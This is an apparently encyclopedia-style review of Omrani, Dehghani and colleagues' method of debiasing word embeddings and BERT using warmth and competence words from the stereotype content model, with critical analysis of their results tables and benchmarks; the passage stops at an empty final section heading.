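# Morteza Dehghani's stereotype-content approach to debiasing language models

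## Stereotypes in language models and the proposal to remove them without naming groups

Debiasing a language model means changing the trained model, or the word vectors it relies on, to weaken stereotyped associations learned from text. Most methods start from words for particular groups, such as "man" and "woman" for gender, or "Muslim", "Jewish" and "Christian" for religion. In *Social-Group-Agnostic Bias Mitigation via the Stereotype Content Model* (July 2023), Omrani, Ziabari and colleagues proposed using word pairs for warmth ("genuine"–"fake") and competence ("smart"–"stupid") instead. The stereotype content model (SCM), a theory in social psychology, places every social group on these two dimensions. The eight authors worked at the University of Southern California and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. Ali Omrani is the first author, and Morteza Dehghani, the last, had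 earlier worked on stereotypes in hate-speech detection.

### How stereotypes get into word vectors

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. A program learns it from the words that appear nearby in a large body of text, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The differences between vectors also reflect relationships between words. The difference between "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between "king" and "queen", so simple arithmetic on the vectors can solve the analogy "man is to king as woman is to what?"

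The same subtraction also returns stereotypes. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, examined a widely used set of vectors trained on Google News articles and found that

man − woman ≈ computer programmer − homemaker.

This can happen without anyone writing that women belong at home. The vector for "nurse" lies closer to "female" than to "male" because training draws on all the words that appear around "nurse". Counting word pairs alone would give the opposite result, since "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers leave the expected gender unstated.

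Bolukbasi and colleagues gave a hypothetical example of how this could do damage. A search engine uses word vectors to judge which pages fit a query for computer science PhD students, and two students' pages differ only in the names John and Mary. Because the vectors place computing terms closer to male names, the search engine ranks John's page above Mary's.

Language models such as BERT, an early one from Google, give a word a different vector in each sentence. They also learn from human text and absorb its associations.

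### What group-specific debiasing does with "man" and "woman"

Group-specific debiasing must first find the association it is meant to remove, using attribute words that define it. For gender, these are pairs of words that differ in little besides gender, such as "man"–"woman", "he"–"she" and "father"–"mother". Subtracting one vector from the other in each pair gives a set of differences. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical procedure, then extracts the main direction or directions that these differences share. These directions define the bias subspace.

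When a single direction *v* of length one represents gender, the gender component of a word vector *w* is the inner product ⟨*w*, *v*⟩, and subtracting ⟨*w*, *v*⟩*v* from *w* removes it. This subtraction is intended only for neutral words such as "nurse" and "doctor", which should not be tied to the attribute words, because words such as "brother" and "queen" have a gender by definition. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted "nurse" to end up equally far from "he" and "she", while "father" stayed close to "man".

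A word has no single vector to correct in a language model, so debiasing requires a different procedure, though it uses the same inputs. Researchers supply attribute words and neutral words, then adjust the model until each neutral word is about equally associated with every subgroup.

In both cases, the choice of attribute words determines which bias the method can find. Pairs of gendered words yield a gender direction, so finding age bias requires another list.

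### Two dimensions for every group

The SCM offers a way round this because it describes what stereotypes have in common. Social psychologists had mostly treated prejudice as a uniform dislike of outsiders. In 2002 Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues, in *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content*, argued that many stereotypes are mixed. On meeting members of another group, they reasoned, people want to know whether these others mean well and whether they are able to act on their intentions. Warmth is the perceived answer to the first question and competence to the second. High and low values on each give four quadrants, each with its typical emotion:

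| | Low competence | High competence |
|---|---|---|
| **High warmth** | Elderly people (pity) | One's own group and its close allies (admiration) |
| **Low warmth** | Welfare recipients (contempt) | Rich people (envy) |

The surveys measured beliefs that people attribute to their society. In the first full study, 73 students and 38 other adults in Massachusetts rated 23 groups by how American society views them. About half the groups drew a mixed stereotype. On a five-point scale, the students gave the cluster with rich people, Asians, Jews and feminists 4.04 for competence and 3.12 for warmth. They gave the cluster with housewives, elderly people and blind people 2.49 for competence and 3.62 for warmth.

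To explain why groups are judged differently, Fiske and colleagues proposed that people see a group as competent if they think it has high status, and as cold if they think it competes with them. Averaged over raters, status and competence correlated at .98 among the students and .97 among the other adults. The student correlation was so high that the researchers asked whether they might have measured one thing twice, but they argued that prestigious jobs, money and education are not the same concept as ability. Competition and warmth correlated fairly strongly, at −.68 and −.53, but the link was weak within individual raters (−.22 and −.11 on average).

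This explanation matters more for debiasing than the map of groups does. If status and competition determine a group's position on the map, then even a group that no researcher has studied should be stereotyped along the same two dimensions, warmth and competence.

Not all psychologists accept warmth and competence as the two basic dimensions. The main rival, the agency–beliefs–communion model of Koch and colleagues (2016), has dimensions close to competence (agency, or socioeconomic success) and warmth (communion), and adds one for beliefs, from progressive to conservative. Others divide warmth into friendliness and morality, and competence into ability and assertiveness. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, in *A Spontaneous Stereotype Content Model*, have since built a wider taxonomy from what people say about groups unprompted. Caldera and Mosso (2026) note, however, that two broad dimensions can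 be enough for judging many groups at once.

Omrani and colleagues chose the stereotype content model because it was prominent and simple, had validated word lists, and had held up across languages and cultures. They also pointed to work suggesting that the competing theories can be reconciled. The cross-cultural evidence is fairly good. In *Stereotype content model across cultures*, Cuddy, Fiske and colleagues tested the model with 1,028 participants in seven European and three East Asian nations, and found support for three predicted similarities along with one difference.

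The word lists are a weaker reason to choose the SCM than they look, because their source could also have supplied a beliefs dimension. *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method* (Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, 2021) also includes dictionaries for politics and religion, with seed pairs such as "conservative"–"liberal". The stronger reason is the SCM's simplicity, though the experiments have to show whether that simplicity has drawbacks.

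### From survey ratings to word lists

The stereotype content model (SCM) began as a theory of stereotypes studied through questionnaires, and researchers needed several other advances before they could remove the stereotype dimensions it describes from a language model.

Nicolas and colleagues built their dictionaries of stereotype content from 341 seed words in the psychological literature, adding opposites where these were missing and marking each word as high or low on its dimension. When they asked 201 people for one-word descriptions of social groups, the seed words covered only 20% of the answers. The list included "thief", for example, but not "robber". They then expanded it automatically with WordNet, a database that links English words to their synonyms and opposites. The expanded set had 14,449 words in 28 dictionaries and covered 84% of the answers in a new study. A word marked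 high can still be negative, as with "aggressive", which is high on assertiveness, a part of competence, although most people would take it as a criticism.

Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021) next examined whether word vectors contain anything like warmth and competence. In *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, they averaged the vectors of the seed words at each pole (warm, cold, competent, incompetent) and used the four averages to place other words on a plane of warmth and competence. They tested this on 3,159 dictionary words that they had not used to build the plane. With the best set of vectors, about 85% of these words fell on the correct side on each dimension.

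Fraser and colleagues then tested 24 groups that surveys had already assigned to a quadrant, and 67% landed where the surveys predicted. They placed each group using the words that crowd workers had written down as its stereotypes, such as "polite" and "respectful" for gentlemen, rather than the group's name. They also removed words that refer directly to a demographic group, because the vectors for those words might carry racial bias. The study is therefore good evidence that word vectors encode warmth and competence, and that people's written stereotypes follow the SCM. It does not show whether the vector for "Hispanic" is closer to the cold and incompetent words, which is what debiasing depends on.

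Dehghani's group came closer to it in *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2023; preprint October 2021). They scored group names directly, by how similar their vectors were to lists of warmth and competence words. For these lists they used the communion and agency dictionaries from *The big two dictionaries* (Pietraszkiewicz, Formanowicz and colleagues, 2019), which cover nearly the same concepts, instead of those of Nicolas and colleagues. They then trained three kinds of hate-speech classifier on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, repeating the training 100 times on different portions of the data, and counted how often each classifier flagged harmless posts that mentioned a given group.

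All three classifiers raised false alarms more often for groups with lower warmth and competence scores. For the classifier built on BERT, a one-point rise in a group's warmth score was associated with 8.4% fewer false alarms, and a one-point rise in competence with 20.3% fewer. The opposite error, missing real hate speech, showed no consistent pattern. These are correlations, and groups that a society looks down on probably also receive more real abuse in the training posts, which could by itself cause false alarms. Still, the result suggested that the two scores could predict part of a model's unfairness across dozens of groups.

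The research moved from predicting bias to removing it in October 2022, when four of the 2023 paper's eight authors posted a preprint, *Social-Group-Agnostic Word Embedding Debiasing via the Stereotype Content Model* (Omrani, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022). They tested the idea only on word embeddings, which they listed as a limitation. The 2023 paper added experiments on BERT. Ungless and colleagues had explored the same idea in 2022; Omrani and colleagues acknowledged this but thought the study lacked the necessary benchmarks.

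### The argument against group lists

Omrani and colleagues object to group-specific debiasing partly because it takes so much labour. Someone has to choose the words that represent each social attribute, and the right words change with time and context. Researchers have done this mostly for gender, and their word lists do not work for other attributes. Omrani's team could apply one established method only to gender, because it needs a list of matched pairs to treat as equals and no such lists existed for race or age. Groups that few researchers study therefore get no debiasing at all. Debiasing every group in turn is not feasible because there are too many groups, and each removal also takes some useful information out of the vectors.

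The original SCM surveys show how much stereotypes depend on context. Early studies had put "Blacks" in the middle on both warmth and competence. When Fiske and colleagues split the category, respondents rated Black professionals as competent but less warm, and poor Blacks as low on both. The middling ratings had averaged two different stereotypes, and either would be hard to detect with a list that treats race as a single contrast.

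The proposed remedy follows from the theory. If a stereotype is an association between a group and some point on the warmth and competence dimensions, researchers can build the bias subspace from "smart"–"stupid" and "genuine"–"fake", just as others build it from "man"–"woman". Once the vectors no longer vary along those directions, no group can be nearer to "stupid" along them than any other. Omrani and colleagues call this approach "social-group-agnostic" because it also covers groups that nobody thought to list.

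Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that projecting out a gender direction mostly hides the bias, because most words keep their positions relative to one another. Omrani and colleagues respond that their approach removes the actual psychological bias subspace, which group-specific methods often capture only superficially. This further claim deserves more suspicion, because they use the same projection algorithms and change only the word pairs. If the problem is removing only one or two directions from a 300-dimensional space, choosing better directions may not solve it.

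### The case for naming the group

Group-specific methods have considerable advantages, most of which come from being specific. In the example of John's and Mary's web pages, the harm and the people who suffer it are known, and the remedy addresses that harm directly by making "computer programmer" equally close to male and female names. Researchers can then measure the two distances again, or rerun the search, and if the gap has not closed, the method has clearly failed.

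Debiasing with gender pairs also leaves language unrelated to gender unchanged. A method that tries to protect groups by removing the difference between ordinary words like "smart" and "stupid" interferes with a lot of language that has nothing to do with groups.

Work from Dehghani's own group gives some support to the group-specific approach. Davani and colleagues concluded from their hate-speech study that understanding the particular biases against different marginalised groups is essential for reducing them. This is compatible with the SCM, in which each group has its own place, but it is in tension with a method whose claimed advantage is that nobody needs to know which groups are involved.

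Omrani and colleagues could leave out group words when removing bias, but they still needed words that stand for women or older people to measure whether bias against those groups had fallen. The SCM method may well help a group that has neither a word list nor a benchmark, but nobody can yet check whether it does.

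## The first experiment: word embeddings

Omrani and colleagues first tried the SCM version on word embeddings, for three attributes that already had word lists: gender, race and age. The existing lists let them compare the SCM version with debiasing that uses a separate list for each attribute. They trained their own vectors, with 300 numbers per word, using Word2Vec (a standard program for learning word vectors) on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million words.

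### From word pairs to a direction

For each SCM dimension, the researchers took 15 word pairs from the dictionaries of Nicolas and colleagues. The warmth pairs include "sociable"–"unsociable" and "honest"–"dishonest", and the competence pairs include "able"–"unable" and "clever"–"foolish". The gender list has 22 pairs, such as "father"–"mother". The race and age lists consist of first names, such as "Brad"–"Darnell" for race and "Tiffany"–"Ethel" for age, so the race results are about names typical of white and Black Americans.

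Omrani and colleagues ran every method 30 times and averaged the scores. For each run, they drew eight pairs at random from a list. They then found the bias direction *v* from the differences within pairs, as in group-specific debiasing, keeping only the first principal component. The age list contains only eight pairs, so every run used the same ones, and the 30 runs cannot show how much the age result depends on the choice of names. The SCM version has two directions, one for warmth and one for competence, and Omrani and colleagues do not explain how their formulas, written for one direction, handle both.

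### Three ways to remove it

The formulas come from Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, who wanted something simpler than hard debiasing, the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues that treats neutral words separately. Dev and Phillips changed every word in the vocabulary in the same way, from *w* to *w*′:

- Subtraction: *w*′ = *w* − *v*
- Linear projection: *w*′ = *w* − ⟨*w*, *v*⟩*v*
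- Partial projection: *w*′ = *μ* + *r* + *β* *f*(‖*r*‖) *v*

Subtraction is a crude baseline that shifts all words by the same amount. Linear projection is the operation already described for gender, applied here to all words. It leaves 299 of the 300 dimensions unchanged.

In partial projection, *r* = *w* − ⟨*w*, *v*⟩*v* is the word's vector after linear projection, and *μ* is the average vector of the words that define the direction. *β* = ⟨*w*, *v*⟩ − ⟨*μ*, *v*⟩ measures how far the word lies from that average along *v*. The function *f*(*η*) = 1/(*η* + 1)², where *η* is the length of *r*, sets how much of *β* the word keeps. A word keeps a quarter if *r* has length 1 and a twenty-fifth if it has length 4. This is meant to remove nearly all of the gender component from "nurse", which has a lot of meaning besides gender and so should have a long *r*, while leaving more of it in "woman".

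### How the experiment measured bias

Both tests also come from Dev and Phillips. The Embedding Coherence Test (ECT) averages the vectors of each group's words, such as the male words and the female words. It ranks a list of professions by their cosine similarity to each average (how closely the two vectors point in the same direction). ECT is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. If "doctor" is the second-closest profession to both averages, and every other profession also has the same rank in both lists, ECT is 1.

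The Embedding Quality Test (EQT) measures the share of analogies, such as "man is to woman as doctor is to what?", that word vectors complete without bias. It covers every combination of word pair and profession, and an answer counts as unbiased if it is the same profession, its plural or a synonym. Dev and Phillips explained that scores are usually very low because the list of synonyms has gaps and a nonsensical answer such as "chair" lowers the score as much as "nurse" does.

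### Results

| | ECT gender | ECT race | ECT age | EQT gender | EQT race | EQT age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| Hard debiasing, group words | 0.92 | – | – | 0.056 | – | – |
| Subtraction, group words | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Subtraction, SCM words | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0.041 |
| Linear projection, group words | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.062 |
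| Linear projection, SCM words | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.073 | 0.044 | 0.051 |
| Partial projection, group words | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.063 | 0.061 | 0.063 |
| Partial projection, SCM words | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.056 | 0.047 |
| Partial projection, all three group lists | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.059 | 0.073 | 0.057 |

The case for the SCM version rests on partial projection. For all three attributes, word pairs that mention no group raised ECT to within 0.03 of what lists made for that attribute achieved. Even this small gap may overstate the SCM version's disadvantage. Dev and Phillips found that projection scores best when the test uses the same words that defined the direction. On a test with gendered words, ECT was 0.996 after projection with those words and 0.943 after projection with first names. Omrani and colleagues print only one list per attribute, so their group-specific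 baselines probably had this advantage.

The results for the other methods support the paper's conclusions less well. Omrani and colleagues write that under ECT the SCM version was better than group-specific subtraction and linear projection or not statistically different from them. That is not true of their age results, where linear projection reached 0.60 with names and only 0.34 with SCM words. For gender, the two versions of linear projection are comparable, but only because neither had any effect. Subtraction made the race score worse with either set of words.

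The EQT results are less favourable still. Under SCM partial projection, the gender score fell from 0.075 to 0.049 and the age score from 0.052 to 0.047, so fewer analogies were unbiased than before debiasing. Only the race score improved, and the group lists did better on all three attributes. Omrani and colleagues advise against reading much into small differences in EQT, which is reasonable given the gaps in the synonym list. But these gaps were the same before and after debiasing, so they don't easily explain why the gender score fell by a third. Debiasing may have damaged the vectors in general and produced more nonsensical answers.

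An appendix extends the ECT comparison to vectors trained on Google News and to more groups:

| | Gender | Black | Asian | Hispanic | Age | Fat–thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial projection, group words | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Partial projection, SCM words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

Omrani and colleagues take this as evidence that the method handles the additional groups and generalises to other embeddings. The SCM version clearly beats the dedicated list for Black names and for age, but they report no scores from before debiasing, so readers cannot tell whether either version improved anything. The three columns in which the two versions tie could just contain the original scores. The near-perfect results of the main experiment also did not carry over. Group-specific partial projection for age scored 0.96 there and 0.51 here.

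### What debiasing cost

Omrani and colleagues also used four benchmarks to check whether the debiased vectors were still useful. Google and MSR consist of ordinary analogies, while WS353 and RG-65 compare the similarity of word vectors with human ratings.

| | Google | MSR | WS353 | RG-65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before debiasing | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Partial projection, gender | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
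| Partial projection, gender and race | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Partial projection, gender, race and age | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Partial projection, SCM | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.33 |

Each additional group list lowers every score, whereas the SCM version lowers them only once. With three attributes to cover, it already does less damage than the lists, and the gap would presumably grow with more. This is probably the experiment's best practical argument for the method, though someone who cares only about gender loses less with the gender list.

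Omrani and colleagues go much further in the paper's conclusion, where they report "improvements on the quality" of the embeddings. In their 2022 preprint, which has the same table, they had concluded only that the method works without lowering quality. Neither conclusion is right, because all four scores fell, by between 16% and 34%.

### Where the ECT gain comes from

Linear projection produced almost none of the SCM version's gain. It left ECT at 0.83 for gender and raised it from 0.69 to 0.74 for race and from 0.30 to 0.34 for age. The rest of the gain appeared only with partial projection, which is odd because partial projection is meant to be the gentler method.

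The formulas may explain the extra gain. Since *r* is the result of linear projection, partial projection as printed equals linear projection plus two terms. The first, *β* *f*(‖*r*‖) *v*, is small and puts back some of the component that linear projection removed. The second, *μ*, is the same vector for every word. Putting bias back should not reduce it, so most of the extra gain would have to come from *μ*. The analysis that follows is this reference's own and appears in neither paper. Adding one constant vector to every word can push ECT towards 1 without making the groups any more alike.

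Take two groups with the vectors (0.2, 0, 0) and (−0.2, 0, 0), and three professions with the vectors (0.3, 0.4, 0), (−0.5, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0). Then add (0, 0, 5) to all five. The cosine similarities are:

| Profession | Group 1, before | Group 2, before | Group 1, after | Group 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.4, 0) | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| (−0.5, 1, 0) | −0.45 | 0.45 | 0.971 | 0.979 |
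| (1, 2, 0) | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.919 | 0.905 |

The groups rank the professions in opposite orders before the addition (ECT = −1) and in the same order afterwards (ECT = 1). The difference between the groups is still (0.4, 0, 0), and every profession is as far from each group as it was. The rankings change because all the vectors now point in nearly the same direction, and the remaining angles depend mainly on the length of each profession's original vector. Both groups therefore rank the profession with the shortest original vector first. Adding a smaller constant, (0, 0, 1), which is shorter than two of the three profession vectors, has the same effect on the rankings.

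Subtraction also shifts every word by a constant, so it cannot change the difference between any two words. Yet it raised ECT from 0.798 to 0.963 in Dev and Phillips' experiment and lowered ECT for race from 0.69 to 0.51 in Omrani and colleagues' experiment. ECT can evidently rise or fall after a shift that removes nothing.

The comparison between the two projections is harder to interpret. Dev and Phillips call the basic form of partial projection, without the *f* term, "functionally equivalent" to linear projection, because every word ends up with the same constant along the bias direction and is otherwise unchanged. Their scores are consistent with this, since ECT was 0.996 after linear projection and between 0.994 and 0.997 after partial projection with three versions of *f*. But their printed formula, which Omrani and colleagues repeat, adds all of *μ* rather than only its part along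 *v*. If Omrani and colleagues' code follows the printed formula, this could explain why the two projections gave such different results in their study but similar results in Dev and Phillips'. It would not explain why linear projection with gender words raised ECT from 0.798 to 0.996 in Dev and Phillips' study and did nothing in Omrani and colleagues'. The two teams used different programs and very different amounts of text, which may have affected the results.

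A control experiment, unlike a toy example, could show how much of the real gain comes from *μ*. It would repeat partial projection with the same *μ* but use a random direction in place of warmth and competence. If ECT for gender still rose to about 0.97, the SCM words would have contributed little to the result.

Earlier papers have used such a control. In *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, Dev, Li and colleagues (2019) tested whether a model wrongly infers a person's gender from an occupation, for example by treating "the accountant ate a bagel" as evidence for "the man ate a bagel". Removing the "he"–"she" direction raised the share of pairs that the model correctly judged neutral from 0.394 to 0.519, while removing a random direction raised it only to 0.405, averaged over eight tries, so the choice of direction clearly mattered. It seems to have mattered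 less in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), which reported that a method with many successive projections scored better on a bias test than a single targeted projection, but that following the targeted projection with random ones gave similar scores to the longer method.

The constant may also account for part of the lost usefulness. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) improved word vectors on similarity and analogy tasks by subtracting the mean vector that all words share and removing a few dominant directions. Adding a shared vector does the opposite of the first step.

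### Hidden bias

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) objected in *Lipstick on a Pig* that projection mostly hides bias. After hard debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and a program can pick up the stereotype from these neighbours. To measure this, they took the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words in the original vectors and had an algorithm sort them into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original gender bias with 99.9% accuracy before debiasing and 92.5% after. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Debiasing lowered its accuracy only from 98.25% to 88.88%.

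They tested hard debiasing and one method that changes how the vectors are trained, but not linear or partial projection. Dev, Li and colleagues argue that projecting all words, instead of only the neutral ones, avoids leftover information. That may help, but it does not obviously stop "nurse" and "receptionist" from staying close together.

Omrani and colleagues reply that warmth and competence are the real bias subspace, which could be true of some stereotypes. But they do not rerun Gonen and Goldberg's tests, and there is reason to expect that their method would do poorly on them. Removing warmth and competence leaves the gender direction in place except where it overlaps with them, so words with a strong gender stereotype should still cluster.

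Such tests were already in use. *Null It Out* (2020) reran Gonen and Goldberg's experiments on its own method, which repeats the projection up to 35 times. *A General Framework for Implicit and Explicit Debiasing* (Lauscher, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019) classed ECT as a test of explicit bias only and added clustering and a classifier to detect implicit bias. The clustering and classifier tests would have been especially informative here because they use distances between words, which do not change when the same vector is added to every word.

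### Combined identities

Kocadag, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Assessing the quality and coherence of word embeddings*, extended the SCM version to combinations of race and gender. They built vectors for more than 1,600 combined identities, either by adding the vectors of a race term and a gender term or by joining them end to end. They applied subtraction, linear projection and partial projection to three widely used sets of word vectors, and found ECT scores of about 0.998 or higher for combined identities in every case.

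These numbers aren't directly comparable with those of Omrani and colleagues, though they look even better and Kocadag and colleagues reprint the earlier table beside their discussion. The two papers use the name ECT for different measures. Omrani and colleagues compare two groups' rankings of professions after debiasing. Kocadag and colleagues rank the identities by their similarity to warmth and competence words before and after debiasing, then correlate the two rankings. A score of 1 means that debiasing left the order unchanged.

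This measures preservation rather than bias removal, and Kocadag and colleagues interpret it as a sign that the vectors keep their structure. They likewise use EQT to check that analogies still work, and they give no EQT score from before debiasing. The study therefore doesn't measure how much bias the method removed. If an identity ranked low on similarity to "friendly" or "intelligent" before debiasing, a score of 0.998 suggests that it still ranks low afterwards, even though SCM debiasing is supposed to weaken that association.

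## The second experiment: the language model BERT

Omrani and colleagues next tried the SCM words on the large version of BERT. They used each of two algorithms to make three versions of the model, one debiased for gender, one for religion and one with the SCM words, and compared all six with the original. They did not build a version debiased for race, so on race they could compare the SCM versions only with the original and the models debiased for gender or religion.

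### Why projection does not carry over

Projection needs one vector per word, but BERT gives "nurse" a different vector in every sentence and in each of its 24 layers, so the word may carry a stereotype in one sentence and not in another. Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, add that it is unclear which of the model's 340 million parameters (the numbers set in training) cause the bias. Dev, Li and colleagues had projected out gender in BERT, but only in its first layer, where a word's vector doesn't yet depend on the words around it.

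The alternative is to train the model a little more. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from what its trainers want. Both algorithms use a loss with two parts:

*L* = *B* + *λR*

*B* is large when neutral words are still associated with the attribute words. *R* is large when the model's vectors have moved far from their original values, and *λ* sets the weight of *R*. Without *R*, training could remove bias by destroying what the model has learned, since a network with random parameters has no stereotypes. Both algorithms give preservation more weight than bias removal, four times as much in one and 7/3 times as much in the other.

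### How DPCE and ADEPT work

DPCE is Kaneko and Bollegala's method. They collect sentences that contain an attribute word or a neutral word, and average each attribute word's vectors over its sentences to get a prototype *e*(*a*). The bias loss is

*B* = Σ ⟨*e*(*a*), *E*(*t*, *s*)⟩²

where *E*(*t*, *s*) is the vector of neutral word *t* in sentence *s*, and the sum covers all attribute words, neutral words, sentences and layers. An inner product is zero when two vectors are at right angles, so training pushes "nurse" towards having nothing in common with either "she" or "he". For *R*, DPCE adds up the squared distances between each word's old and new vectors in the sentences with attribute words.

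Yang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *ADEPT*, thought this too destructive. Their method leaves BERT's own parameters alone and trains a prefix of 40 artificial tokens that goes in front of every input. The prefix has 1.97 million parameters, against 335 million for the whole model. For each subgroup *g*, such as male or female, they average the attribute words into one prototype and calculate how its closeness is shared out among the neutral words:

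*p*(*t* | *g*) = exp(−‖*e*(*g*) − *e*(*t*)‖² / 2*ρ*²) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all neutral words)

The constant *ρ* controls how quickly the value falls with distance. The male and female prototypes each have a list of these values, and *B* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two lists, a standard measure of difference that is zero when they are identical. "Nurse" can therefore stay close to both "he" and "she" if it has the same share in both lists. *R* is a similar measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the original and debiased models.

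### What the SCM version changes

The neutral words, such as "doctor", stay the same in every version, and only the attribute words change, from "he" and "she" to lists of warm, cold, competent and incompetent words. DPCE should make "doctor" unrelated to both "intelligent" and "stupid", while ADEPT should give it the same share in both lists.

ADEPT handles one attribute at a time, so in each pass through the training data Omrani and colleagues debiased first for warmth and then for competence. They also tried setting warmth words against competence words, with no neutral words, and saw no discernible difference. When they plotted the words afterwards, many warm and cold words had moved closer together, but most of the competence pairs had not. They suspect that a better adaptation of ADEPT would improve the results.

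The paper's text mentions 16 word pairs per dimension, but its appendix lists 25 words for each pole. The appendix also puts "dependent" under competent and "independent" under incompetent, the reverse of the list for word embeddings. This mistake doesn't affect DPCE, because its bias loss treats all attribute words alike. ADEPT averages the words at each pole, so a misplaced pair reduces the contrast between the poles, but one pair in 25 probably has little effect.

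Omrani and colleagues took the training sentences for the gender version from news commentary alone, but used both news commentary and books for the religion and SCM versions. A difference in results between the gender and SCM versions could therefore come from the source texts as well as from the words used for debiasing.

The experiment also lacks a comparison with a model debiased for gender and religion together. This is the natural comparison, because the practical case for the SCM is that it replaces many group lists with one procedure. Omrani and colleagues explain that DPCE would have needed sentences containing words from only one attribute, and that they could not find enough. But the alternation they devised for ADEPT should work as well for gender and religion as for warmth and competence, and they do not report trying it.

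### The four benchmarks

StereoSet is a set of fill-in-the-blank and next-sentence items on gender, profession, race and religion. Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), in *StereoSet*, had crowd workers write three options for each item. For "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", the options are "soft" (the stereotype), "determined" (the anti-stereotype) and "fish" (unrelated). The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the anti-stereotype, ideally 50. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of comparisons in which it ranks a meaningful option above the unrelated one, ideally 100. The combined score is

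ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

The original BERT has an LMS of 84.4 and an SS of 58.8, so its ICAT is 84.4 × 41.2 / 50 = 69.5. A model that always picks the stereotype has an ICAT of 0, and one that guesses at random has an ICAT of 50.

CrowS-Pairs (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) has 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "People who live in trailer parks are alcoholics" and the same sentence with "mansions" in place of "trailer parks". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, and the ideal score is 50. Nangia and colleagues compare only the probability of the words that the two sentences share, so that a sentence doesn't rate as more probable just because it contains a more common name.

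The Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) puts words into simple sentences such as "This is …" and measures how strongly the model associates, for example, male names with career words and female names with family words. The ideal effect size is 0. Kaneko and Bollegala point out that SEAT can detect a bias but can't show that none exists.

GLUE is a collection of ordinary language tasks, and it serves here to check that debiasing has not damaged the model.

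### Results on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs

| | Original | DPCE gender | DPCE religion | DPCE SCM | ADEPT gender | ADEPT religion | ADEPT SCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAT, gender | 63.6 | 68.0 | 63.5 | 68.8 | 71.7 | 68.7 | 69.2 |
| ICAT, profession | 68.8 | 70.3 | 67.9 | 73.5 | 73.6 | 74.4 | 74.7 |
| ICAT, race | 71.7 | 72.6 | 71.7 | 73.7 | 79.3 | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| ICAT, religion | 67.5 | 67.7 | 65.8 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 68.6 | 71.5 |
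| ICAT, overall | 69.5 | 71.0 | 69.0 | 72.9 | 76.0 | 73.9 | 74.8 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 55.7 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 52.7 | 50.4 | 55.7 | 54.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race | 60.4 | 59.0 | 58.4 | 68.6 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 61.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 67.6 | 69.5 | 65.7 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 64.8 |

With DPCE, the SCM version has the best ICAT in every domain, beating the gender version on gender and the religion version on religion. With ADEPT, the gender version is best everywhere except on profession, where the SCM version leads by 1.1 points. The algorithm mattered more than the words, since the weakest ADEPT model (73.9 overall) scored higher than the strongest DPCE model (72.9).

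An ICAT score also doesn't show whether a lead comes from less bias or better language modeling. Under DPCE, the SCM and religion versions have the same overall SS (56.1), so the SCM version's 3.9-point lead comes entirely from its higher LMS (83.1 against 78.7). It removed no more bias than the religion version but damaged the language model less. Compared with the gender version, the SCM version is also slightly less biased (56.1 against 57.1).

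The ADEPT results pose a harder problem for the theory. Gender words raised the race score more than SCM words did, and they raised the religion score more than religion words did. Omrani and colleagues suggest that StereoSet's race items often involve gender stereotypes too, and quote one about what women notice in Egyptian men. That could explain the race result, but it doesn't obviously explain the religion result. If a list of gender words can lower bias across four domains, the effect is not specific to warmth and competence, and may come from something all versions share, such as the neutral words.

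On CrowS-Pairs, Omrani and colleagues report that under DPCE the SCM version did better than its rivals in two of the three categories. They do not discuss the third, race, where its score rose from 60.4 to 68.6, meaning it preferred the stereotyped sentence in about 42 more of the 516 pairs than the original BERT did. The improvement on religion, from 67.6 to 60.2, is similar in percentage points but amounts to only 8 of 105 pairs. The race result also contradicts the paper's claim that the SCM version consistently beats at least one group-specific model across all benchmarks, since it did worse than both of them on race.

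### Where SEAT disagrees

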